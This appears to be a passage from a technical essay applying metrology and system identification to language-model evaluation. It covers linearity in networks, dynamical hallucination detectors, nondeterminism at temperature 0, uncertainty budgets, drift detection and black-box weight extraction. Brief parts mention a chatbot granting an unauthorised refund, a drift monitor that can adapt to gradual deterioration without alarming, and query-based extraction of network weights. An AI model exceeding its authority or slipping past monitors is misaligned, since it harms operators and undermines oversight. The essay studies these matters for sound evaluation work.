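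A further test used a sinusoid that swept through the frequencies. Its maximum amplitude and power spectrum were almost the same as those of the noise used for the fit, yet the nonlinear model's errors were much larger. Near the resonance, the circuit's output had grown far beyond anything in the original records. Schoukens and Ljung's observation that a few points determine a plane but not a curved surface explains the result. In a system with memory, the surface covers the states as well as the inputs, so an input within the tested range can still drive the system into states that the fitting data did not include.

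### From test prompts to use

Evaluations of language models often extrapolate in the same way. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 short questions and it fails on 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. That margin applies to other questions sampled the same way, but not to 50-turn conversations or tasks in which the model can send emails and edit files.

A long conversation can also have the same problem as the swept sinusoid. Each message may resemble a test prompt, but together the messages form a context that no test contained. The experimenter therefore needs to compare whole contexts with those in the tests, including their length, their languages and the tools used so far, and not just individual messages.

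Schoukens and Ljung advise validating a model on every relevant kind of input. For a language model, this means setting aside whole categories of prompts for validation. For example, an experimenter can test whether a relation fitted to short conversations extends to greater length by checking it on long ones, but not by checking it on a random tenth of the short ones. Success on long conversations is not evidence that the relation holds under other untested conditions, such as in a new language.

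### How small changes spread inside a network

Any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes, so a linear model of a network might work for small changes even if it fails for larger ones. Two studies from 2026 test this assumption, but they read and alter internal values, so they are not black-box measurements.

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) treat the layers of a network as steps in time. The state is the last token's activations, with all other tokens' activations held fixed. For each prompt, they approximate the effect of a small change in this state with a 32-dimensional linear model. The model predicts how much a push at each layer in a direction associated with a concept, such as toxicity, will change the final score for that concept. They then make the same push in the full network and measure the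 result on other prompts.

They did this for ten text-classification tasks and three sizes of GPT-2. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains across the layers was 0.77 for the smallest model, 0.81 for the middle one and 0.995 for the largest. The linear model also helped them spread a push efficiently over several layers. In the largest GPT-2, equal pushes at every layer generally needed two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared pushes) as the efficient spread to get the same effect.

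The study tests linearity less thoroughly than its correlations suggest. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gains, and in some tasks the gain rises almost steadily from layer to layer, so any model with a rising curve would score well. The measured gain is also half the difference between the effects of a positive and a negative push, divided by the size of the push. If the response is $g\epsilon+c\epsilon^2$, the squared term cancels and the result is $g$ however large $c$ is, so this measurement cannot detect even-order distortion. The evidence on scale comes from three old models of one family, and each linear model is valid only near the prompt for which it was calculated.

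Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly altered the numbers representing an input token in a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how disturbances of different sizes spread through its layers. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant in the middle ones and shrank in the last. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to $r^{0.993\pm0.007}$, where $r$ is the initial size, so doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled the disturbance there, as in a linear system. This relation did not hold for very small disturbances because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. The layer measurements gave similar results on a second model, Phi-4-mini.

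The generated text behaved very differently. Jaca and colleagues switched off random sampling, so the model always chose the token with the highest score. At first, the disturbed and undisturbed runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed. It entered the context and affected everything after it, and the runs quickly separated. About 90 per cent of the pairs of runs followed this pattern.

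Choosing the highest-scoring token works like a relay. If two tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a disturbance that adds 0.005 to the second score doesn't change the text, but one that adds 0.02 does. Jaca and colleagues interpret the separation as a sign of chaos but acknowledge that the jumps prevent a reliable estimate of an exponential growth rate, the usual measure of chaos.

Local linearity is therefore hard to exploit in black-box experiments. Token probabilities are a better output to measure than the chosen words, because they can change gradually. The input is harder to change gradually, since the smallest possible change to a prompt is one character or token, and even that may be too large for a linear model to hold.

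### Fitting dynamical models to generated text

Some researchers have tried to fit dynamical models to a language model's output alone. Their main tool is the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by linear equations for a larger set of variables. Consider the system

$$p(t+1)=0.9\,p(t),\qquad q(t+1)=0.5\,q(t)+p(t)^2 .$$

The $p^2$ term makes the system nonlinear. Adding the variable $r=p^2$ gives $r(t+1)=0.81\,r(t)$ and $q(t+1)=0.5\,q(t)+r(t)$, so the equations for $p$, $q$ and $r$ are all linear. Most nonlinear systems would need infinitely many extra variables to become linear, so analysts use a finite number and accept some error.

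In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) use this idea to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They convert each token of an answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, reduce each vector to 500 numbers, and append products of some of these numbers. They then use least squares to find the matrix that best predicts each vector from the one before it. They fit one matrix to answers labelled correct and another to answers labelled hallucinated.

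For a new answer with $L$ tokens, they calculate the one-step errors of both models, $\epsilon_{c,k}$ for the correct one and $\epsilon_{h,k}$ for the hallucinated one. The score is

$$\Delta\mathcal E=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\epsilon_{h,k}^2}-\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\epsilon_{c,k}^2}.$$

Text that scores below a chosen threshold counts as hallucinated. The next table gives the balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct and hallucinated text. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The ranges cover five embedding models.

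| Dataset | Test set | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, summaries | 8,000 entries | 80–99% |
| FELM, answers in several subjects | 100 entries | 64–68% |
| WikiBio, biographies | 32 entries | 65–69% |

The results on the other two datasets are not near-perfect, as they were on HaluEval. On FELM, an early version of GPT-4 reached 67 per cent, about the same as the best dynamical model. Wilson and Akrout report each figure at the threshold that maximises it, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably give lower figures, especially with only 32 test biographies.

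If the two groups of summaries in HaluEval differ in style or length, the method may partly detect those differences instead of truth. The score depends on length because it adds up errors over the whole answer. Suppose that on every text the hallucination model has an error of 1.01 per token and the correct model an error of 1.00. The score for an answer of $L$ tokens is then about $0.01\sqrt L$, or 0.05 for 25 tokens and 0.10 for 100. A threshold of 0.07 would separate short answers from long ones, whether or not they were true. Matching the two groups for length and source would test this explanation.

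It is also doubtful that the matrices describe how the language model generates text. With the Llama-3 embedding, which gave the best result on HaluEval, each vector reflects the tokens after it as well as those before it, so the "current" vector already contains information about the next one. When Wilson and Akrout fitted the matrices with one embedding model and tested them with another, balanced accuracy mostly fell to between 50 and 57 per cent, with a maximum of 63. They see the results above 50 per cent as a sign of universal properties, but choosing the best threshold can also raise a result above chance.

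The hallucination detector ignores the prompt, so it is not an input-output model. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) adds separate matrices for safe and unsafe prompts and uses the method to find unsafe answers. It measures success by the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of unsafe answers found with the share of warnings that are correct. On the Aegis safety dataset, including the prompt raised $F_1$ from 72.8 to 77.0 per cent for answers of at least 150 tokens with the Llama-3 embedding. A guard model trained for that dataset reached 86.8 per cent.

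Part of their motivation is that a harmless-looking prompt and reply can be unsafe together, as when a customer asks where a parcel is and the chatbot grants an unauthorised refund. But the score pools errors from separate models of the prompt and the reply, so it has no term for the interaction between them, just as testing $u_1$ and $u_2$ separately on the squaring device misses their interaction. The score could capture the interaction only if the embedding of the reply already took the prompt into account.

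### Guarantees for telling two systems apart

Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, analyse when this kind of comparison must succeed. They assume that each class of text follows its own linear system,

$$z_{k+1}=A z_k+\xi_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the extended vector for token $k$ and $\xi_k$ is independent Gaussian noise. Both systems must be stable, so that the effect of any starting vector dies away.

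They first show that the distribution of single readings may not distinguish two systems whose dynamics differ greatly. For example, suppose $z$ is a single number and the two systems have $A=0.9$ and $A=-0.9$, each with a noise variance of 0.19. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of $0.19/(1-0.81)=1$, so their histograms are identical. But the first system changes slowly, while the second usually switches sign at every step. One-step prediction separates them easily, with a mean squared error of 0.19 for the right model and $1.8^2+0.19=3.43$ for the wrong one.

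The second result is that the probability of choosing the wrong system falls exponentially with the length of the text. The extra error of the wrong model, 3.24 in the example, is what Akrout and Wilson call the discriminability $\delta^2$. For noise with zero mean and variance $\sigma^2$, the number of tokens needed for an error probability $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\delta^4}\ln\frac1\varepsilon .$$

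By this formula, halving $\delta^2$ quadruples the required length, while reducing the error probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles it.

These guarantees apply to the two linear systems, and to text only as far as those systems describe it. Akrout and Wilson show that errors on HaluEval are nearly Gaussian, but this does not establish that successive errors are independent. The correlation check that Schoukens and colleagues applied to the oscillator would test their independence directly. Akrout and Wilson also find that the average score, divided by its standard deviation, grows with $\sqrt L$ as predicted. Many sums of weakly related errors grow this way, so the agreement only weakly supports the linear model.

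The fitted models have passed only tests based on one-step prediction. Under the stability assumption, a simulation without noise would approach the same average vector from any starting point. If the slowest-shrinking part of the difference from that average falls by a tenth at each token, only 1 per cent of it remains after 44 tokens. The simulation would therefore predict the same ending for every long reply, though the model may still help to sort finished answers.

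## Reference standards, repeatability and drift

A response curve or fitted model becomes a calibration only when it comes with enough information for other people to rely on it. For ordinary instruments, this information goes into a calibration certificate, which according to Levene contains the expected values from the standard, the values the device gave, and the uncertainty. A useful certificate also states the test conditions and how long the result remains valid. These requirements are harder to meet for neural networks. There are no known values for honesty as there are for arithmetic. A provider can also replace the whole model overnight, even though a network's weights don't wear out.

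### Where known values come from

The simplest reference is an exact solver, such as PolicyEngine's calculator or the one in MathBode. If no solver exists, the experimenter can build a known answer into a synthetic task, for example by putting an invented delivery date on page 200 of a contract and asking the model to find it.

A network built to a known rule can be used as a reference to check the test method. For example, the equation of the recurrent unit from the step tests gives a time constant of 8.7 steps for small inputs. Before measuring how fast a chatbot adapts to a new instruction, an experimenter can run the same analysis on this unit. The analysis is wrong if it gives 5 steps instead of 8.7.

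References contain errors too. If 2 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98 per cent, and the test can't distinguish between models that score near that level.

Honesty and helpfulness have no reference values. A tester can often check whether a statement is true, but that does not establish whether the speaker is honest, since honest people make mistakes and dishonest people sometimes tell the truth. Helpfulness depends on who is asking. The nearest parallel in metrology is the hardness of metals. In a Rockwell test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal, and the depth of the dent determines the hardness number. This number is defined only by the procedure, but laboratories get comparable results because they all follow it and check their machines on the same reference blocks. A fixed panel of raters and a fixed set of prompts could make helpfulness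 scores comparable in the same way, though the scores might not predict what other people find helpful.

### Accurate models that disagree

Testers often use a second neural network to score qualities like these. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that predictive accuracy does not make such a network a stable instrument. Here, a measurement is stable if equally legitimate models produced by the same learning process give about the same reading for the same observation.

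In Žliobaitė's demonstration, two linear models estimated air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. They had similar mean squared errors on both the training period and a later one, similar robustness to noise, and similar calibration in the machine-learning sense. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the measurement is not well defined, and that the disagreement does not justify calling one model valid and the other invalid.

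That conclusion is too strong for temperature, because a reference exists. If the gap between two models depends on the true temperature, the average error of at least one of them does too. Plotting each model's error against the reading of a reference thermometer would show which. The first step of a metrological calibration would reveal this dependence, but mean squared error doesn't show it because it pools all temperatures.

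The argument is much stronger without a reference, and Žliobaitė expects the greatest risk with latent or abstract quantities. Two language models judging helpfulness could each agree with human raters on 90 per cent of answers and still rank two chatbots in opposite orders, if one mistakenly favours long answers and the other short ones. Comparing several judges would reveal this, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement with a reference, because they may share an error.

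In *AI in Science* (2025), Žliobaitė traces the difficulty to how the instrument gets its response curve. Physics and design determine a thermometer's curve in advance, while a learned instrument's curve also depends on its training data and on modelling choices. Training therefore adds to the instrument's uncertainty. A developer can estimate how much by training the network several times, but a customer who rents a commercial model cannot.

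### What metrology institutes offer

In its position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the National Physical Laboratory proposes that these institutes contribute methods for evaluating uncertainty, standard data sets, and traceability, which links a measurement back to a national standard. It says the continuing assessment of AI algorithms is probably outside their remit, and concedes that metrology's thoroughness makes rapid development difficult. The laboratory's own projects include work on heart recordings, mammograms and pollen classification, where experts can supply a reference diagnosis or identification.

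NIST, the American institute, publishes a catalogue of AI metrics and accepts submissions from anyone. One entry is "compliance rate", the percentage of prompts a model complies with. The definition specifies what to count but gives no reference value, and NIST states that a listing is not an endorsement or validation. Testers can already use these institutes' methods, but no certified standard for a chatbot's honesty is currently available.

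### Repeatability at temperature 0

Repeatability is the agreement between readings taken in quick succession under the same conditions, while reproducibility is the agreement after something has changed, such as the day, the laboratory or the instrument. The obvious way to test a language model's repeatability is to send it the same prompt many times at temperature 0, the setting at which it always chooses the most probable token, but even then the replies often differ.

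In a 2025 experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer gives

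$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1 .$$

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The order in which its software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. Rerunning the same batch would produce the same outputs, but a user cannot see or control the other requests in it. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

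*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding differences are so small that they change the chosen token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. After that token, the replies diverge, as they did in Jaca and colleagues' experiments.

Reading token probabilities instead of words avoids these jumps but does not remove the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This pattern is expected if rounding shifts a token's log-odds by a small amount $\delta$, because its probability $p$ then changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

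### Commercial models in October 2026

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's. The 70 prompts asked whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. Each answer had to include a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent each prompt five times a day on two days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts did not get the same reply all five times on the first day.

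| Model and route | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

Over the two days, at least one label changed in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and route. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic alternative that did well in the same study, but the counts come from simple comparisons of stored replies.

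Suzuki requested temperature 0, but most of these results were not produced at that setting. Eight of the combinations rejected it and four ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 both accepted it and answered without a separate reasoning stage. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's reasoning models reject it. Many current models can therefore no longer be tested at temperature 0, and the experimenter has to measure the random variation.

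The usual measure of repeatability, the share of distinct replies, can be misleading because its minimum falls as the number of runs rises. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), which requested temperature 0, GPT-4.1 gave 120 different replies in 120 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 33. Each scenario had 20 runs, so even a perfectly repeatable model would score 5 per cent. The 1,000 replies about Feynman score only 8 per cent, yet the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random differed at least 92 per cent of the time. The probability that two runs differ is a better measure because it does not depend on the number of runs. For the labels in Suzuki's study, this probability ranged from 0 to 14 per cent.

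Temperature 0 also has a statistical drawback. *GYROval* (2026) cites an analysis by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance of an estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The variance rises by this amount if the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging many replies per question at temperature 1 then gives scores with a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0 each question scores either 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 1/4, so the same precision takes three times as many questions. With only one reply per question, the variance is 1/4 at either temperature.

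The second change occurs if high probabilities are more common, with density $2p$. The average probability of success is then 2/3. Temperature 0 turns every probability above one half into a certain success, and three quarters of the questions have a probability above one half, so the score rises to 3/4. Whether 3/4 is the wrong answer depends on the temperature at which people will use the model.

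### How many replies a test needs

If a model says "yes" with probability $p$, the standard error of the observed share in $n$ independent replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With 100 replies and a rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin is about 10 points either way. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 7 points, so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent between Monday and Tuesday is well within ordinary variation. Reducing the standard error of a single test to 1 point takes 2,500 replies.

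The formula assumes independent replies. If an experimenter sends ten prompts ten times each, and every prompt always gets the same answer, the 100 replies amount to only ten independent observations of prompts of that kind, and the standard error is 16 points rather than 5. Near temperature 0, new prompts are usually more informative than extra repeats, but some repeats are still needed to establish the noise floor. In Kaplanski's study, undisturbed runs ended in different clusters 35 per cent of the time. Without those runs for comparison, the effect of the injected text would have looked much larger than it was.

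### Wording as a disturbing influence

A strain gauge's reading changes with temperature even when the strain does not. Metrologists call temperature an influence quantity here, and they either hold it constant or vary it and include its effect in the uncertainty. Prompt wording is also an influence quantity in a test of arithmetic or medical knowledge, because the knowledge being measured should not depend on whether the question begins with "Calculate" or "Work out".

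In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), changing the prompts raised the share of distinct replies at temperature 0 from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. The lower figure in each pair is the noise floor, so the changes had an effect well above it. But they may have altered only the phrasing of the replies, because the measure counts any difference in text.

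Comparing meanings is more useful but needs a careful design. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) scored the similarity of replies to medical questions. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.968 with identical prompts and 0.966 with reworded ones, so wording made almost no difference. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 with identical prompts and 0.962 with reworded ones, so its replies were more alike when the wording changed. This can't happen on average if both figures come from the same prompts and the same measure, because replies to different wordings vary by chance as well as by wording. The reworded prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the replies more uniform than those in the repeatability test. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter should repeat every wording several times and compare the variation within wordings with the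 variation between them.

### An uncertainty budget

Adel and colleagues stress that a measurement without a stated uncertainty is incomplete. An uncertainty budget lists every source of uncertainty with its size. If the sources are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares. The following budget is for an imaginary model that scores 80 per cent on 400 questions, averaged over five wordings.

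| Source | How the experimenter estimates it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and random replies | $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/400}$ | 2.0 points |
| Wording | Spread of 3 points between wordings, divided by $\sqrt5$ | 1.3 points |
| Day and server | Spread between sessions | 1.0 point |
| Errors in the answer key | Second expert checks a sample | 1.0 point |
| Total | Square root of the sum of squares | 2.8 points |

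Doubling the total gives a margin of nearly 6 points at about 95 per cent confidence. The first row alone would have given 4.

The budget also depends on how the result will be used. Someone who will use the model with one untested wording should enter the full 3 points for wording, which raises the total to 3.9. Quadrupling the number of questions would then lower the total only to 3.5. Many published error bars cover only the first row, so they shrink as a benchmark grows even when most of the uncertainty has other sources.

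### Right once and right every time

An average score can be the wrong quantity for someone who needs a correct answer every time, even if it has a good uncertainty budget. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models solve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants.

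The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86 per cent (range 80.5 to 92.4). They reached 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so these failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete inability to do the task.

Part of the fall is arithmetic. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gives four right answers in a row 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. The consistent score therefore depends on how many answers it covers and on whether mistakes cluster in a few difficult families. Unless it is compared with the score expected from independent mistakes, it should not be read as evidence of a weakness beyond the single-try error rate.

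The scores also do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to people. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text will see a different mix of errors.

### Stating the conditions

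A thermometer's calibration certificate may be valid only at a certain depth of immersion. Similarly, a language model's test results may hold only for the exact version, settings, full prompts, date and access route used, so the model's name alone does not identify what was tested. In Suzuki's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages in repeated runs for 11 of 70 prompts through one route, but for only 1 of 70 through the other.

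Hardware can also affect repeatability. When Suzuki ran an open model with batch-independent software on one type of processor, every stage of a document-checking system gave identical results on different days and machines. Moving the system to another type of processor changed 34 of 776 labels. Customers of a commercial service cannot see its processors, although OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

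### Detecting that the model has changed

The thermocouple with a metal ingot inside shows any drift whenever the ingot melts. A tester can similarly send a fixed set of prompts at the start of every session and compare the replies with stored ones. The calibration is valid only while the two sets of replies differ by no more than the noise floor.

A permutation test checks whether the replies differ between the two dates by more than chance would explain. The tester collects several replies to each prompt on both dates and calculates how much they differ between dates. The tester then shuffles the dates among the replies to each prompt many times, recalculating the difference each time. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, so the real difference should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the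 real one.

This test suits a case in Suzuki's data, where Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs within each day, but one or two labels, depending on the route, differed between the days, although the model's identifier had not changed. Ten replies can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of these separate the old label completely from the new one, so the p-value for one such prompt is 0.8 per cent. Testing 70 prompts gives 70 chances of a false alarm, and a strict correction lowers the threshold from 5 per cent to 0.07 per cent. Reaching that threshold with a single prompt takes at least seven replies a day. Runs within one day may also share server conditions, so a tester should spread the initial runs over several days to avoid mistaking a change in those conditions for a change in the model.

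Small changes take many replies to detect. If the share of "yes" answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent between two dates, a standard test at the 5 per cent level detects the change only about 30 per cent of the time with 100 replies on each date, and about 81 per cent of the time with 400.

The choice of prompts matters too. A small shift $\delta$ in the log-odds moves the share by $p(1-p)\,\delta$, while the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Their ratio is

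$$\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)},$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$. A prompt that the model answers correctly 99 per cent of the time needs about 25 times as many replies to reveal the same shift. A set of easy questions is therefore a poor detector of small changes, although it is useful for catching a serious failure.

At PTB, Germany's metrology institute, Esche, Ho and colleagues tested a different kind of detector in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* (2025). The network they monitored sorts images of vehicles, as speed-enforcement equipment does because trucks and cars may have different limits. A second network learned to predict the first one's outputs from its inputs alone. It then checked its predictions over a moving window of images and raised an alarm if accuracy fell more than 3 per cent below the initial level.

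| Change to the vehicle network | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Four updates with more training images | No |
| Replacement by a larger network trained for the same task | No |
| Replacement by a network trained on horses, birds, cars and trucks | Yes |

In the last case, accuracy fell below 40 per cent. Esche and colleagues wanted to allow harmless updates, so the first two results are partly intended. But the monitor keeps learning from the outputs it checks, so it can adapt to a gradual deterioration without raising an alarm. Fixed prompts with stored replies avoid this problem because every new reply is compared with one from the original date.

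For regulated instruments, the International Organization of Legal Metrology recommends a stricter method, a cryptographic hash of the network's weights. This short code changes completely if any weight changes, so it detects every update but does not show whether the update was trivial or replaced the entire network. Computing it also requires access to the weights. Behavioural tests can show how the outputs have changed on the chosen prompts, but a result within the noise floor does not establish that the model is the same, and if the difference is significant, the tester must still repeat the calibration.

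## What input-output data can determine about a network

Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. A hash of the weights would tell them apart, but no behavioural test could. Whether input-output data determine how a network computes its function is therefore a separate question from whether they determine the function itself, meaning the network's output for every possible input, including untested ones.

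Engineers discuss both questions under the name identifiability, which asks whether input-output data can single out one model among the candidates. If $f_\theta$ is the function that a model computes with parameters $\theta$, the parameters are identifiable when

$$f_\theta(u)=f_{\theta'}(u)\ \text{ for every input } u\quad\text{only if}\quad \theta=\theta' .$$

The Hammerstein model fails this condition because one of its coefficients is redundant. More data would not change this, because the condition already assumes that the experimenter has tried every input.

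### The same responses from different states

A linear system whose state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers follows

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t),$$

and its impulse response is $h(k)=CA^{k-1}B$ for $k\ge1$. Now describe the state by $z=Tx$ instead, where $T$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and the impulse response is

$$CT^{-1}\,(TAT^{-1})^{k-1}\,TB=CA^{k-1}B .$$

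Every $T$ cancels. Since the impulse response determines the output for any input from rest, no such experiment can distinguish the two descriptions.

The system $y(t)=0.6u(t-1)+0.3u(t-2)$ shows how different the insides can be. One device stores the last two inputs and adds them up with weights 0.6 and 0.3. Another stores its present output $z_1$ and the part $z_2$ of its next output that is already settled, and updates them by

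$$z_1(t+1)=z_2(t)+0.6\,u(t),\qquad z_2(t+1)=0.3\,u(t),\qquad y(t)=z_1(t).$$

An impulse makes both devices produce 0.6 and then 0.3. The input-output record cannot show whether the memory holds past inputs or future outputs.

The change of coordinates from $A$ to $TAT^{-1}$ preserves the eigenvalues, which set the system's time constants and resonances. An experimenter can therefore find out how quickly the effect of past inputs fades, at least for the part of the state that the input affects and the output shows, without learning what information the state stores.

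### What no experiment reveals about a linear system

Measuring the whole state removes this ambiguity about coordinates but does not always make the system identifiable. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) assume that the experimenter measures every state variable exactly and can choose any input. They ask what remains unknown if every experiment starts from the same state.

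Consider two variables that obey

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1+b\,x_2+u,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=a\,x_2 ,$$

with $x_2=0$ at the start. The input never reaches $x_2$, so it stays at zero and the numbers $a$ and $b$ have no effect. A model with $a=-1$ fits every recording as well as one with $a=1$. But if something outside the experiment pushes $x_2$ slightly away from zero, the disturbance dies out in the first model and grows without limit in the second.

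Ulusarslan and colleagues call the set of states that the starting state and the inputs can reach the visible subspace. If it has $k$ dimensions out of $n$, a single persistently exciting input is enough to determine the dynamics inside it. The dynamics outside it remain completely undetermined, with $n(n-k)$ free parameters. In the example, $n=2$ and $k=1$, so there are two unknowns, $a$ and $b$. The candidate systems would respond differently from another starting state, so this ambiguity has practical consequences, unlike a change of coordinates.

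In Ulusarslan and colleagues' simulations of systems with many zero coefficients, whether one experiment could determine the full system depended heavily on the starting state. One experiment was enough in 27 per cent of cases when about a quarter of the starting values were nonzero, and in all cases when none were zero. The researchers also tried four fitting methods on systems with ten state variables. Without noise, three of the methods recovered the visible part almost exactly but still had substantial errors for the system as a whole, which a good fit to the recording did not reveal.

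The theorem covers only linear systems, but someone testing a chatbot can have the same problem. Suppose the chatbot has a memory store that only its provider can fill, and the store is empty in every test. No set of prompts will then show how the chatbot behaves when the store is full.

### Different weights, same function

The simplest networks to analyse use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. A ReLU is off when $z$ is negative and passes $z$ on unchanged when it is positive. A network with one such unit might compute

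$$y=3\max(0,\,2x-1)+1 .$$

Its output is 1 up to $x=0.5$, where the graph bends, and then rises with a slope of 6. Queries reveal the bend and the slope but not the separate factors 3 and 2, because for any positive $c$

$$\frac3c\,\max\bigl(0,\;c\,(2x-1)\bigr)+1$$

is the same function. With $c=0.5$ the network is $6\max(0,x-0.5)+1$. It could also have two identical units with outgoing weights of 1 and 2.

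*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes to such networks that no black-box test can detect. These include rescaling a unit, merging identical units, reordering the units of a layer, and deleting a unit whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. A layer of eight units has 40,320 possible orders, all with the same behaviour.

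These changes are harmless, so an experimenter would like them to be the only ones. Fefferman proved in 1994 that for networks of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, the complete input-output function determines the architecture and the weights up to trivial equivalences. The theorem requires perfect knowledge of the function, which no finite set of queries provides by itself.

### Recovering small networks from queries

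Away from its bends, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, so a few measurements describe each piece. In the one-unit example, inputs of 0 and 0.1 both give 1, so the graph is flat on the left. Inputs of 2 and 2.1 give 10 and 10.6, so the slope on the right is 6. The two lines cross at $x=0.5$, and an output of exactly 1 there suggests that this is the only bend between 0.1 and 2.

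When a network has several inputs, the experimenter can also use a bend to find the relative weights of the unit that causes it. For $3\max(0,2x_1-4x_2+1)$, the slope changes by 6 across the bend along $x_1$ and by 12 along $x_2$, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 in size. When both inputs increase by equal amounts, the slope changes by 6, not the 18 expected if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite. Once the experimenter knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and study the second layer in the same way.

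*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used this principle to recover small networks almost exactly. The table gives the number of inputs, units in each hidden layer, and outputs.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Upper bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 66,000 | $4\times10^{-12}$ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | $9\times10^{-8}$ |
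| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | $7\times10^{-13}$ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $4\times10^{-8}$ |

These results depend on favourable conditions. The experimenter knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received the complete output, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues considered only one assumption essential, that the network uses piecewise-linear units, and expected later work to relax the others. They also noted that adding noise or returning only the most likely label would defeat their method.

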